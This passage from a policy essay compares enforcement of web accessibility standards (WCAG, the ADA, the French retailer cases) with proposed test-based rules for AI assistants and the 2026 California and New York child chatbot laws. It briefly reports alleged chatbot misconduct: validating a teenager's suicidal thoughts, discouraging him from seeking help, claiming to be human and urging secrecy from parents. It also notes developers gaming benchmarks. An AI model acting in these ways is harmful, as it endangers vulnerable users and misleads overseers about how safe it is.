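| Languages | English and Polish | A Welsh speaker assumes that the result applies to Welsh |
| Date and result | 3–21 November 2026, no failures on 299 unreadable labels and none on 59 readable ones | Nobody can tell how old or how strong the evidence is |
| Tester | The organisation's name and who paid it | The developer marks its own work |

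System instructions are the text a company gives the model before the user's conversation begins. A company that wants to keep them secret could give the tester a copy and publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word.

A useful rule in the WCAG 3 draft allows a claim to cover only part of a product but requires it to include everything testable within the stated boundaries. Under a rule like this, an AI developer could limit its claim to medicine labels but could not leave out the blurred ones without saying so.

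### Which updates should void a claim

A claim should lapse when the company changes anything that could alter the tested behaviour. Such changes include a new, retrained or compressed model, new system instructions, a new safety filter, and a different way of shrinking photographs before the model receives them. A new button colour wouldn't affect a claim about medicine labels, though it might affect a WCAG claim. Adding Welsh wouldn't void a claim for English and Polish, but the claim wouldn't cover Welsh until somebody tested the app in Welsh.

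Companies that build on another company's model may not know when it changes. Their contracts should require the supplier to tell them, or to keep the tested version available.

A full test takes weeks, so a product updated weekly would hardly ever have a valid claim if every update voided it at once. The developer could keep the old version running until the new one passes. Alternatively, the claim could remain valid for 30 days if the new version handles all of 59 unreadable labels correctly. A test of 59 labels is too small to check the 1% limit, but large enough to catch a serious decline in performance.

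Claims should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if nobody reports a change. Otherwise a claim could remain in place for years after an undisclosed update made it false.

### Laws that cite old versions

W3C published WCAG 1.0 in May 1999, 2.0 in December 2008, 2.1 in June 2018 and 2.2 in October 2023. Laws follow more slowly. The Section 508 rules for US federal agencies still require version 2.0. In April 2024 the US Justice Department chose version 2.1 for state and local governments, although 2.2 was six months old. (It later extended the deadlines.)

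When a law cites a fixed version of a standard, companies know what they must do, and a private consortium cannot change the law by publishing a new document. But people wait years for improvements that W3C has already agreed.

W3C reduced the cost by making versions 2.1 and 2.2 mainly add criteria, so that a page that meets the newest version also meets the older ones. When it dropped the obsolete parsing criterion from 2.2, it added notes about that criterion to 2.0 and 2.1, which laws still cited. WCAG 3 breaks this pattern, because W3C expects a page that meets 2.2 at AA to meet most, but not all, of the new minimum. W3C lists the cost of conforming to two versions at once among the risks.

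### A contrast formula that nobody has replaced

The contrast formula is the best-known case of a precise rule that stayed in use after people lost confidence in it. The grey #777777 narrowly fails against white, at 4.48. Against black, the same grey scores (0.1845 + 0.05) / 0.05 = 4.69 and passes. APCA, a proposed replacement based on newer research into how people see text, scores the grey at about 71 on white and 31 on black, on a scale where black on white scores about 106. So the pair that fails WCAG 2 is the one APCA rates as much more readable.

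This arithmetic shows that the formulas disagree, not which is right. Only reading tests with people who have low vision could show that.

One person who has tried to use the newer method is pawn002, in the 2026 essay *Safe on Paper*. The writer built Contrast Chaser, a colour tool that spread through US federal agencies, and came to believe that the official formula passes text that some people with low vision cannot read. The essay calls these false passes documented but gives no figures. It explains that the formula ignores the size and weight of letters. (The WCAG criterion does set a lower minimum for large text, but that is a crude adjustment.)

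pawn002 wanted to add APCA to the tool but found that teams that followed it could break the existing rules. Three groups had to agree: people worried about delays, people worried about liability, and people responsible for consistent rules across the organisation. The writer left the official text standard untouched, presented APCA as extra guidance and waited for a good moment to ask the leadership. It worked, but slowly.

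The conflict is narrower than the essay suggests, because designers can protect users without breaking the law by choosing from the smaller set of colours that pass both tests. W3C has not chosen a replacement. According to pawn002, a W3C subgroup evaluated APCA and then became inactive. The September draft of WCAG 3 still has a placeholder for the contrast measure.

*Safe on Paper* predicts the same outcome for AI safety tests. Once contracts and official guidance name a benchmark, replacing it means changing all of them together. Developers also learn to pass the benchmark without learning which failures it was meant to detect. The essay recommends expiry dates, a named process for replacing outdated tests, proof that a test detects the failures it targets, and seats for affected people in decision-making groups.

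The essay draws on one practitioner's experience, and part of its diagnosis goes too far. It claims that people with low vision had no structured role in revising WCAG, but W3C made low vision an explicit part of the working group's remit in 2015, though that work did not produce a new formula. The strongest of the four pieces of advice is to prove that a test catches real failures, which a community can do without waiting for a standards body. It could show its members replies that passed the test and ask whether any would have misled a user.

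### Reopening a rule without weakening it

Expiry dates put pressure on a committee to update a rule, but they also help opponents of the rule, who need only keep the committee arguing until it lapses. If WCAG 1.0 had expired after five years, it would have lapsed in May 2004, more than four years before its replacement was ready. With the same limit, version 2.1 would have lapsed four months before 2.2 appeared.

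It is safer to let claims and test sets expire but keep the rule in force until the committee agrees on a new one. The drawback is that a bad rule can survive for decades, and the contrast formula may be an example. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every two years, at least force the committee to look at the evidence and publish its reasons for leaving a rule unchanged.

Reviews can weaken a standard. When W3C rewrote WCAG 1.0, it moved clear language from the highest priority to optional advice. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept almost all the existing criteria and added 26 new ones. This suggests that communities should add to a standard rather than rewrite it, unless it is failing badly. They could also ask for a rule that loosening a criterion requires published evidence and the agreement of the people it protects. Developers would need a way to challenge obsolete criteria, or that veto would also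 preserve mistakes.

A standard can keep its fastest-changing parts outside the main text. For WCAG 3, W3C is exploring a registry of readability measurements for different writing systems, so that it can add a script without republishing the standard while keeping the measurements binding. An AI standard could keep its photographs in a similar registry and replace them every few months.

Whoever updates the photographs could still weaken the rule by choosing easier ones. The community can check for this by testing a weak model on both sets. If it fails on 30% of 300 old photographs but only 20% of 300 new ones, the new set is almost certainly easier, and the community should send it back. A good model fails too rarely for this check, since three failures on the old photographs and one on the new could be due to chance.

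## Giving a requirement legal force, and why most websites still fail

Accessibility standards have become binding in four main ways, which differ in who can act when an organisation breaks the rule. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Route | Web example | Who can act on a breach | Medicine-label example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's promise | A company advertises that its software makes websites meet WCAG | A consumer-protection agency, and in some places customers | A developer advertises that its assistant meets the rule |
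| Contract or purchasing rule | Section 508, for US federal agencies | The buyer, and under Section 508 disabled people too | A health service buys only assistants that pass the test |
| Regulation that cites the standard | The US rule for state and local government websites | The regulator, and often the people harmed | A regulator requires every assistant that reads photographs to meet the rule |
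| Court order or settlement | The French order against the retailer Carrefour | The parties, who can go back to court | A court gives one developer six months to meet the rule |

### Promises and purchases

A developer's promise is the quickest way to give a requirement legal force because it needs no legislation, but the developer chooses the wording. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a target that its models do not fully meet, so one bad answer about a blurred label would not show that the company had misled anyone. A dated claim that a specific version passed a specific test is much easier to prove false.

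In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, alleged that the company accessiBe had falsely advertised that its AI could make any website conform to WCAG. The company sells a widget, which is software that a site owner adds to a page. The Commission also alleged that accessiBe had presented reviews as independent without disclosing its links to the reviewers. The company agreed to pay $1 million. The final order, in April 2025, forbids it to claim that its automated products can make a site conform unless it has evidence for the claim.

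The order did not repair the sites that had already installed the widget, and disabled customers can still sue the sites' owners. The monthly figures in UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* add up to 1,416 suits that year against companies using some kind of accessibility widget, though UsableNet sells competing services and so has a commercial interest in this finding. Similarly, a developer that falsely advertised that its assistant reads labels without inventing doses could settle by deleting the advertisement, without fixing the assistant.

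Purchasing rules apply to the product itself. Section 508 generally requires federal agencies to buy technology that meets the standard, and a disabled employee or member of the public can complain to the agency or sue it. Section 508 gives them no claim against the supplier, though the supplier may lose the sale. One large buyer could similarly require AI systems to pass the medicine-label test, without waiting for a new law, and could demand proof before paying.

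A contract normally gives rights only to the people who signed it, so a blind patient whose AI assistant works badly would depend on the health service to take up the complaint. The contract could reduce that dependence by requiring the supplier to retest the assistant whenever users report a certain number of failures.

### One rule, sixteen years

A regulation also covers organisations that would never make a promise. But governments can change their minds, and a community may have to wait a long time, as one American rule shows.

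Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bans disability discrimination by state and local governments. The Justice Department has held since 1996 that this ban covers online services, according to Dhenin's *The Justice Department Just Shut Disabled People Out of Essential Online Services* (2026). But neither the Act nor the department's regulations defined an accessible website, so a blind resident who could not complete an online form had a legal right but no set test for whether the website violated it.

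The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives the history. In July 2010 the department asked the public about a possible rule for governments and businesses, and received about 400 comments. In 2015 it split the project in two, and in 2016 it asked for comments on a rule for governments alone. Commenters proposed deadlines ranging from immediate compliance to ten years. In December 2017 the department withdrew both requests for comment, saying it was still evaluating whether specific standards were "necessary and appropriate".

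The department resumed work on the rules for governments in 2023 and adopted a final rule in April 2024. The rule cited WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the level lawmakers usually choose. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had a year longer.

On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department postponed both. The larger governments now have until 26 April 2027, and the smaller ones, along with special districts such as water authorities, until 26 April 2028. The change took effect at once, and the department invited comments afterwards.

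The department's main reason was that it had overestimated what governments could do. Associations of universities and school districts had written about shortages of money and staff. The department had also expected technology to make the work easier, but concluded that generative AI still could not reliably repair inaccessible material on a large scale.

The department also feared lawsuits against governments that missed the deadline. Individuals can sue under Title II and win their legal fees and a court order for repairs, so the department could not protect these governments just by promising not to enforce the rule against them. The deadline had force because people outside the government could enforce it, which is also why officials who wanted to relax it had to change the rule itself.

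A third reason was that the rule cites the fixed 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, but that text links to explanatory pages that W3C can edit at any time. The department argued that these pages "alter the requirements" and leave governments without fair notice. This is a poor reading of WCAG, because the explanatory pages add no requirements. Still, a company fighting an AI rule could make the same argument about a test set that changes every few months. A law that cites such a rule should therefore set out in advance how and when the test photographs may change.

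The EU connects law and standard more loosely. Its accessibility law sets broad requirements, and a company that follows the matching European standard, EN 301 549, is presumed to comply, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. Experts can then update the details without a new law. A new version came out on 2 September 2026 (Luken, 2026, *France’s major court decision supporting digital accessibility under the EAA*). There is still some delay, because the presumption applies to a version only after the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

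### What the advocates replied

Before the postponement, the National Federation of the Blind told the White House budget office that the rule was already a compromise, reached after 14 years of consideration. The federation also reminded the Justice Department that governments need not do anything that would impose an undue burden. A group of accessibility organisations said that a delay would penalise the universities that had done the work on time.

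The Department of Justice answered that governments would have to spend time documenting an undue burden instead of repairing their sites, and that nobody should need a legal defence for missing an impossible deadline. It did not think postponing the deadline penalised governments that had complied early. It accepted that some disabled people would have to request an accessible version of a document and wait for it, but expected the postponement to lead to better access eventually. Chris Danielsen of the Federation told Dhenin that the decision was "a real betrayal of the promise of the ADA".

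The department's figures probably overstate the case for the delay. It estimated that the delay would save about $2.8 billion over ten years, after discounting future costs. About $1.0 billion of that comes from paying the large start-up cost a year later. Another $1.7 billion comes from maintaining accessible sites for one year less within the ten-year period, so most of the saving comes from not providing access for a year. The department could not quantify the benefits that disabled people would lose. Its earlier analysis, which assumed the longer deadlines, had estimated the rule's benefits at an average of $4.5 billion a year and its costs at $3.2 billion.

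The department's guide for local officials, *State and Local Governments* (2026), still gave the 2027 and 2028 dates in late July. But the department is considering substantive changes to the rule and has not ruled out another delay. Meanwhile the general ban on discrimination still applies, so residents are in roughly the same legal position as in 2010.

All the useful duties in this rule were due to start on the same distant date, so one postponement delayed them all. A community asking for an AI rule could also request a smaller duty that starts immediately, such as publishing the assistant's failure rate on unreadable labels. Developers would still have time to meet the 1% limit, and if a government later postponed it, everyone could still see how far each product was from meeting it.

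### What a scan of a million home pages shows

Every year WebAIM runs an automated checker on the home pages of a million leading websites. In February 2019 it found WCAG failures on 97.8% of them. The figure had fallen to 94.8% by 2025 but rose to 95.9% in 2026 (Ott, 2026, *This, Still Not for Everyone*).

Actual conformance is lower than automated checks suggest, because a checker misses most kinds of failure. *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (Accesibilidad en la Web, 2026) quotes a passage from the 2026 results that puts full conformance at levels A and AA at "certainly lower than 4.1%". In its 2019 report, WebAIM thought the real figure might be below 1%.

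However, a page fails if it has even one fault, so a page with a single faint line of text counts the same as one that a blind person cannot use at all. In 2025, 23.4% of the pages had five or fewer detected errors.

The number of errors per page is more informative, but it has not improved much either. The average page had 59.6 errors in 2019, 51 in 2025 and 56.1 in 2026. Pages also grew, from an average of 782 elements (pieces such as headings, links and images) in 2019 to 1,257 in 2025, so the share of elements with an error fell from 7.6% to 4.1%. WebAIM distrusts this measure because adding harmless elements to a page lowers the share without removing any barrier. The fall therefore may not mean that designers are building each element more carefully.

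The scan covers only home pages, so it does not directly measure the accessibility of a checkout or a benefits form. It also cannot show whether visitors were able to complete their tasks. After 2019, WebAIM changed how it chooses the million sites, which makes small differences between years hard to interpret.

The same six faults account for 96% of the errors detected: faint text, images without a text alternative, unlabelled form fields, empty links, empty buttons and pages that do not identify their language. All six can be fixed without new research. Identifying a page's language usually takes a few characters of code, yet 15.8% of pages still failed to do it in 2025, down from 33.1% in 2019. Over the same years, the share of pages with empty buttons rose from 25% to 29.6%.

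The scan also suggests that law may make a difference. In 2025, pages with .gov addresses, which belong to American public bodies, averaged 19.6 errors, while shopping pages averaged 71.2. The .gov average had fallen by about 36% since 2019, compared with 14% for all pages. Federal agencies have long had to follow Section 508, so these differences are consistent with binding rules working. But government pages may also be simpler, and they carry fewer of the advertisements that WebAIM found on the pages with the most errors. The figures don't show how much of the difference is due to law.

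### Suing businesses one at a time

Shops, restaurants and other American businesses come under a different part of the ADA, Title III. The Justice Department said in 2010 that it was considering a web rule for them but never issued one, so no federal regulation requires a shop to meet a particular version of WCAG. Disabled customers and their lawyers sue to enforce the general ban on discrimination.

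Launey and Vu (2026), whose law firm defends businesses, counted 3,117 such suits in federal courts in 2025, up 27% from 2024 and up from 814 in 2017. UsableNet counted 3,195 federal suits in 2025 and another 1,919 in the state courts of New York and California, but reported that federal filings had fallen slightly. Both counts depend on how the researchers search court records, so the volume is more certain than the trend.

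Federal courts in New York received 1,021 of the suits that Launey and Vu counted, while those in California received four. More accessible websites in California are unlikely to explain the difference. Appeals courts there have ruled that the ADA does not cover businesses that exist only online, whereas most New York judges who have considered the question think it does. Chatbots have no physical premises either, so a legislator who wants a disability law to cover them should name them in the law rather than leave judges to decide whether a chatbot is similar enough to a physical business.

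The usual complaint about these suits is that the company pays, the lawyers move on and the website doesn't change. UsableNet found that 1,427 suits in 2025, equal to 45% of its federal count, were against companies that had already been sued. This fits the complaint but does not prove it, because a company may have fixed the first fault and then introduced another, or a second customer may have sued before the repairs were finished.

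The incentives favour a quick payment. Under Title III, a customer who wins in federal court gets an order for repairs and legal fees, but no damages. If the company settles early, it can pay the lawyer much less than the repairs would cost, and the customer may have little power to insist on them. The suits also fall heavily on smaller firms. Of the cases UsableNet tracked, 64% were against companies with less than $25 million in annual revenue.

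The best defence of these suits is that few others enforce the law. Without them, a blind customer of an ordinary American shop would have to hope that the Justice Department took an interest in that shop's website. The suits also reach large companies, since 36% of the 500 biggest online retailers faced at least one in 2025. Improving the settlements would make more sense than stopping the suits. A settlement over an AI system could name the criterion, the test and the date, and require that somebody independent run the test and that the result be published. Anyone could then see whether the company had fixed the problem or only paid to end the case.

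### The loss against Auchan

In France, disability associations have used the courts to get repairs rather than settlements. The European Accessibility Act has required many private businesses, including online shops, to make their services accessible since 28 June 2025. It exempts service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover.

Two associations, apiDV and Droit Pluriel, began by asking visually impaired people about their experiences. They then formed a committee of blind and partially sighted testers with technical knowledge, according to Silktide (2026), a company that sells accessibility software. In July 2025 the associations sent formal notices to four retailers, Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, and gave them until 1 September to comply. In November, with help from the lawyers' group Intérêt à Agir, they asked the courts for urgent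 orders.

A court in Lille ruled on the Auchan case in early May 2026. The associations' audit had found serious failures in 13 of the 19 sections it examined, and the court agreed that the site did not meet accessibility standards. It still rejected the claim, because an older French disability law covers only companies with a turnover above €250 million, and the subsidiary that ran the site had a turnover of €144 million in 2024.

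The newer law, which implements the European Act, applies "without prejudice" to the older one, and the judge took this to mean that the higher threshold survived. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *L'accessibilité des sites internet en France, un cadre juridique encore flou* (2026) reports that the judge acknowledged a gap between the law's ambitions and the protection it gave to visually impaired people, but did not consider this a reason to set the threshold aside. The firm points out that European case law requires national judges to interpret their own law, as far as possible, to achieve a directive's purpose.

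The associations appealed within days. If the ruling stands, French companies with a turnover between €2 million and €250 million could avoid a duty that the EU meant them to have. The associations had the better evidence but lost because of three words that had nothing to do with accessibility. Any community that gets its criterion into law should have a lawyer check how the new text fits with existing law. It should also ask for a size threshold that counts the whole corporate group, because an AI developer could also run its assistant through a small subsidiary.

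### The order against Carrefour

Carrefour accepted that the law applied to it, but relied on an audit it had commissioned, in which its online grocery service met 71.21% of the French accessibility criteria. On 4 June 2026 a court in Caen treated that score as proof that Carrefour had breached the law. According to Taylor Wessing, the court wrote that the site "cannot be merely a little accessible, it must be fully accessible". The remaining faults included missing image descriptions, poor contrast, badly labelled links and incompatibility with assistive technology.

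Carrefour also argued that the court should ask only whether disabled people could use the service in practice. The court refused and insisted on checking each criterion. This makes a breach far easier to prove, because nobody has to argue about how much difficulty is too much. The drawback for users is that many of the problems blind people meet fall outside the criteria, so a site could score 100% and still be hard to use.

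The court gave Carrefour six months to comply, after which it would owe €500 for each day of delay, and awarded the associations a provisional €10,000. It declined to suspend the website and app in the meantime because that would have shut out all other customers too. The six months ended on about 4 December 2026. In a second article, Silktide (2026) reports that Carrefour planned to reach 100% by the end of the year and reserved the right to appeal.

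The associations won in Caen using the company's own figures, which could lead other companies to measure less. Germany's accessibility authority may also be discouraging companies from reporting faults, because it treats such reports as a sign of risk. Taylor Wessing has seen it send follow-up questions to businesses that had notified it of their own failures in 2025. Those questions are reasonable, but a company that kept quiet might have avoided them. An AI law should require every developer to publish its results and should punish a missing report more severely than one that shows poor results.

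A court could be just as strict with an AI developer if the rule set a permitted failure rate, because the judge could insist on full compliance with that limit. If the rule gave no number, the developer could offer its own "71%", and the judge would have no standard to measure it against.

Deboisière (2026) reports in *Accessibilité numérique* that the French consumer authority, the DGCCRF, has begun its own inspections of online shops but expects its first results only in early 2027. The associations obtained their order more than six months before that. According to Luken, associations of visually impaired people also announced a collective action against the French tax authority in June 2026 over its website.

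### Why the gap persists

Most websites still fail accessibility standards after more than 25 years of guidelines and many laws. People usually offer five explanations, but not all of them would apply to AI, where a few large developers supply the models behind most assistants.

Cost is a real obstacle for a small town with old documents and no web specialist. The Department of Justice attributed 53% of the cost of its rule to small governments. Cost is a weaker excuse for a large retailer with unlabelled buttons, and weaker still for a leading AI developer, which can spread the expense of one repair over millions of users. The developer's main problem may be the repair's side effects, such as refusals to read clear labels.

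Many site owners have never heard of WCAG and inherit the faults of the software they use. In 2025, pages built with Divi averaged 27.6 errors, and those built with 1C-Bitrix averaged 97. The software may not be the whole cause, since the two tools may attract different kinds of customer. A leading AI developer knows about a failure once a community has sent it the test results, but the thousands of businesses that build products on its models may not. The safest place to fix a common failure is therefore in the model they all share.

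In a joint statement quoted by Kaulfersch (2026), the French associations blame the retailers' record on "a lack of political will within the companies" rather than on ignorance or technical difficulty. WebAIM (2026) similarly argues that barriers persist partly because organisations find it easy to overlook their effect on disabled people. Much the same would apply to AI. A developer may know exactly how often its assistant misleads blind users and still give the repair lower priority than a feature that more customers have asked for.

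**Weak monitoring.** No regulator can inspect every website by hand. Sweden's regulator was supervising 39 online shops in March 2026, according to Silktide, and Germany's screens sites with automated tools, which miss many accessibility problems. Each test of an AI system takes far more work than an automated scan, but there are few products to test. Testing ten assistants on 299 unreadable labels would produce 2,990 replies, which a small team could grade in a few weeks. The regulator would still need the developer's help to know which version it had tested.

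Carrefour told the court that its site changes every day, and the court did not accept this as an excuse. Constant change does make it harder to keep a site accessible, since an editor can add a faulty image an hour after an audit. The problem would be at least as bad for AI, because one update can change an assistant's answers to everybody overnight. But a repair to the assistant also reaches everybody at once, whereas a million site owners each have to fix their own empty buttons.

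French penalties are low for a large company. Fines go up to €7,500 for an offence, or €15,000 for a repeat, and authorities can add together the fines for each service and duty, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital accessibility*. Carrefour's penalty of €500 a day comes to €182,500 over a full year. Silktide puts the group's worldwide sales at roughly €90 billion a year, so that equals a little over one minute of sales. The publicity and legal costs may have worried the company more.

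This last explanation would carry over to AI most directly. A fixed daily penalty large enough to close a village shop would hardly affect a leading developer. Switching off the faulty feature would affect the developer, but it would also take label reading away from the blind people who asked for the rule, much as suspending Carrefour's site would have shut out its customers. A penalty set as a share of turnover, rising for as long as the assistant fails the test, would put pressure on the developer and leave the feature running.

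## The 2026 chatbot laws for children as a test case

Two American states wrote behaviour requirements for chatbots into law in 2026. California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September, and a New York law signed on 28 October both list things that a chatbot should not say or do when the user is under 18. Bereaved parents and child-safety groups had demanded such rules. OpenAI, which would have to comply with them, co-wrote an early version of the California law.

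### From a veto to Adam's Law

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), describes this case and seven others involving teenagers or young adults.

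The analysis also cites a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general collected reports from parents. Parents said that some chatbots had claimed to be real humans who felt abandoned when talking to children. Others had pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to hide these from their parents. Adam's Law has a provision corresponding to each of these behaviours.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, sponsored California's first attempt at a strict law. The bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead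 to a total ban" on chatbots for minors, and added that keeping young people away from AI would not prepare them for a future full of it. His worry about a ban was reasonable, because almost any chatbot is capable of failing once. Newsom signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm and some extra protections for users known to be minors.

Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and in December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243. Whichever won more votes would have prevailed. CalMatters reported that critics called OpenAI's move manipulative. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*. The merged version dropped Common Sense Media's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk, and a ban on pupils' smartphones in schools.

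Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called the merger a breakthrough but wanted legislators to handle the matter. He argued that a constitutional amendment would be hard to revise and that hearings would let the wider public comment. In March, a coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups published an open letter against OpenAI writing its own regulations. Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and limits on enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort before it reached the ballot.

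Padilla and Assembly members Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan authored SB 1119, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and built it on the measure's framework. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final text 39 to 0 three days later. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose father publicly supported it.

### Who wrote which words

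The table compares the merged ballot measure with the bill as the committee summarised it in late June and with the final law.

| Subject | Ballot measure | June bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic talk | Prevent simulated romance if it is sexually explicit or materially interferes with real relationships | Not listed separately | Prevent any expression or simulation of romantic interest |
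| Emotional dependence | Prevent outputs designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance on the AI | Not listed separately | Prevent encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Child at risk | Tell a linked parent "in a timely manner" | Tell a linked parent within 12 hours | If the threat is credible and imminent, tell a linked parent or offer a direct route to a crisis line |
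| Audits | Yearly, including tests of actual outputs | Yearly, under the attorney general's regulations | Every two years, on policies and practices |

Some clauses of the ballot measure survived almost word for word, including those on discouraging breaks and on asking for gifts to maintain the relationship. Common Sense Media and OpenAI submitted the measure together, so its text doesn't show which of them wrote a particular phrase.

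Some of the changes after June made the bill stricter, and others made it more lenient. A teachers' union had asked for a ban on simulated intimacy, affection and friendship, and two other groups wanted parts of New York's stricter bill. The final law added clauses on romance, emotional reliance and claims to a special relationship with the child, but none on friendship. Business groups had objected to yearly risk assessments, punitive damages and the term "excessively sycophantic". The final law requires an assessment before each new or substantially changed chatbot, no longer mentions punitive damages, and refers instead to "excessive praise or flattery". Each change matches a request from some group, but the timing doesn't prove who persuaded the legislators.

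In its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI welcomed that the law leaves room for "responsible uses of memory". Under the June draft, children's conversations would have been deleted within 48 hours by default. OpenAI also points out that its own rules for under-18s already prohibit romantic engagement, encouraging emotional dependence and claiming to be human. On these points, the law mostly made OpenAI's existing promises binding on every company, which probably made the law easier for OpenAI to support.

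Families kept a narrower right to sue. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation. Adam's Law removes the child-specific duties from SB 243, so the $1,000 minimum no longer applies to those duties. It still applies to the suicide and self-harm protocol, which stays in SB 243.

### What California's law requires

SB 1119 (full text in GovBuddy, 2026) covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide, expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

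A company that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. The most serious are encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, drug or alcohol use, or harm to others, and engaging in or depicting sexual abuse or obscene material. The chatbot should not try to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device, or discourage the child from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult. Other clauses cover:

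- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively, or discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, or showing advertising that breaks the law's limits
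- helping the child to evade parental controls or hide their use

The law requires "reasonable measures", so one forbidden reply does not automatically put the company in breach. A prosecutor has to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, and the law sets no failure rate that would settle the question.

Other rules are much easier to check. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and a child may use it for no more than one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Anyone with a child's test account and a clock can find out whether the time limits work.

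Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must also assess the risks to children and take steps to reduce them. A company that excludes children avoids nearly all these duties and only has to check ages and publish an outline of how it does so. For some companies exclusion will be the cheapest way to comply, so the law could still cause some of the exclusion that Newsom cited as his reason for vetoing AB 1064.

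| Date | What begins in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, and SB 243's child-specific rules end |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols, default settings and the 14 behaviour clauses |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's complaints system and for companies' first tests of their safety controls with children and parents |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots |
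| 1 January 2032 | Audits extend to companies with annual revenue below $500 million |

The first two dates leave a gap in protection. SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know are minors to take breaks, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. As the new law is worded, those duties end six months before their replacements begin. Other laws still apply in the meantime, but a legislature should normally keep an old protection until the new one is in force.

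### What the auditors see

From 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out these audits. The separate law that creates the register, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids auditors to seek a job with a company while auditing it, or to audit a company in which they have an interest that would compromise their independence. The first audits are due by the day registration becomes compulsory, so some companies could finish theirs before these detailed rules apply.

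The auditor can see all the documents reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The report must describe the company's policies, its safeguards and the tests it ran on those safeguards. The auditor does not have to try the chatbot, so a company could complete an audit without any outsider having tested the chatbot's replies.

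The ballot measure, which OpenAI co-wrote, would have given outsiders better evidence about the behaviour of OpenAI's chatbot than the law that replaced it. It would have required the attorney general to make auditors test actual outputs through controlled accounts, including by deliberately trying to provoke failures.

The public sees only the company's child-safety policy and a high-level summary of the audit, which the company must post within 90 days. The attorney general receives a longer summary and can demand the full report "for cause", but the company can redact it and the attorney general must keep it confidential. The June draft would have given researchers some access and required a yearly public report. The legislature justified the secrecy as necessary to protect companies' proprietary information. That could justify withholding details of how a safeguard works, but it hardly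 justifies withholding the safeguard's failure rate.

The attorney general and certain other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost $5 million. Unlike France's fixed daily penalty against Carrefour, the maximum penalty rises with the number of children affected. Of these officials, only the attorney general can ask a court to order changes.

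A child, or a parent acting for them, can sue over the crisis protocol, the protective settings and the 14 behaviours. They can win damages, unlike customers who sue over inaccessible websites under federal law. However, they must show actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. If a chatbot tells a child it is human but the child is unharmed, the parent can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under this law.

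### New York's twelve features

New York's law prohibits "unsafe" features instead of requiring reasonable measures against them. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines these as design features that do any of the following at any point in a conversation:

1. suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, including as a fictional character
2. state or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority
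3. present outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals
4. flatter the user
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted
6. use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
7. deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
8. simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse
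10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
11. put engagement ahead of safety guardrails
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The law covers almost any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation. It exempts customer-service, research and technical tools that can only discuss their own subject, as well as systems that businesses use internally. It requires no audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that this leaves companies about two months to prepare.

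Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. As introduced, the bill let affected users sue. Under the final text, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so New York families depend on that office to take up their cases. The attorney general can seek damages, penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

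The definition also leaves unclear what counts as one violation. If a chatbot tells one child in 10,000 that it has feelings, a court could count each such reply as a violation, count the whole feature as a single violation, or decide that a rare mistake is not a "design feature". The amount a company owes could differ by millions of dollars depending on the reading.

### Age checks, privacy and free speech

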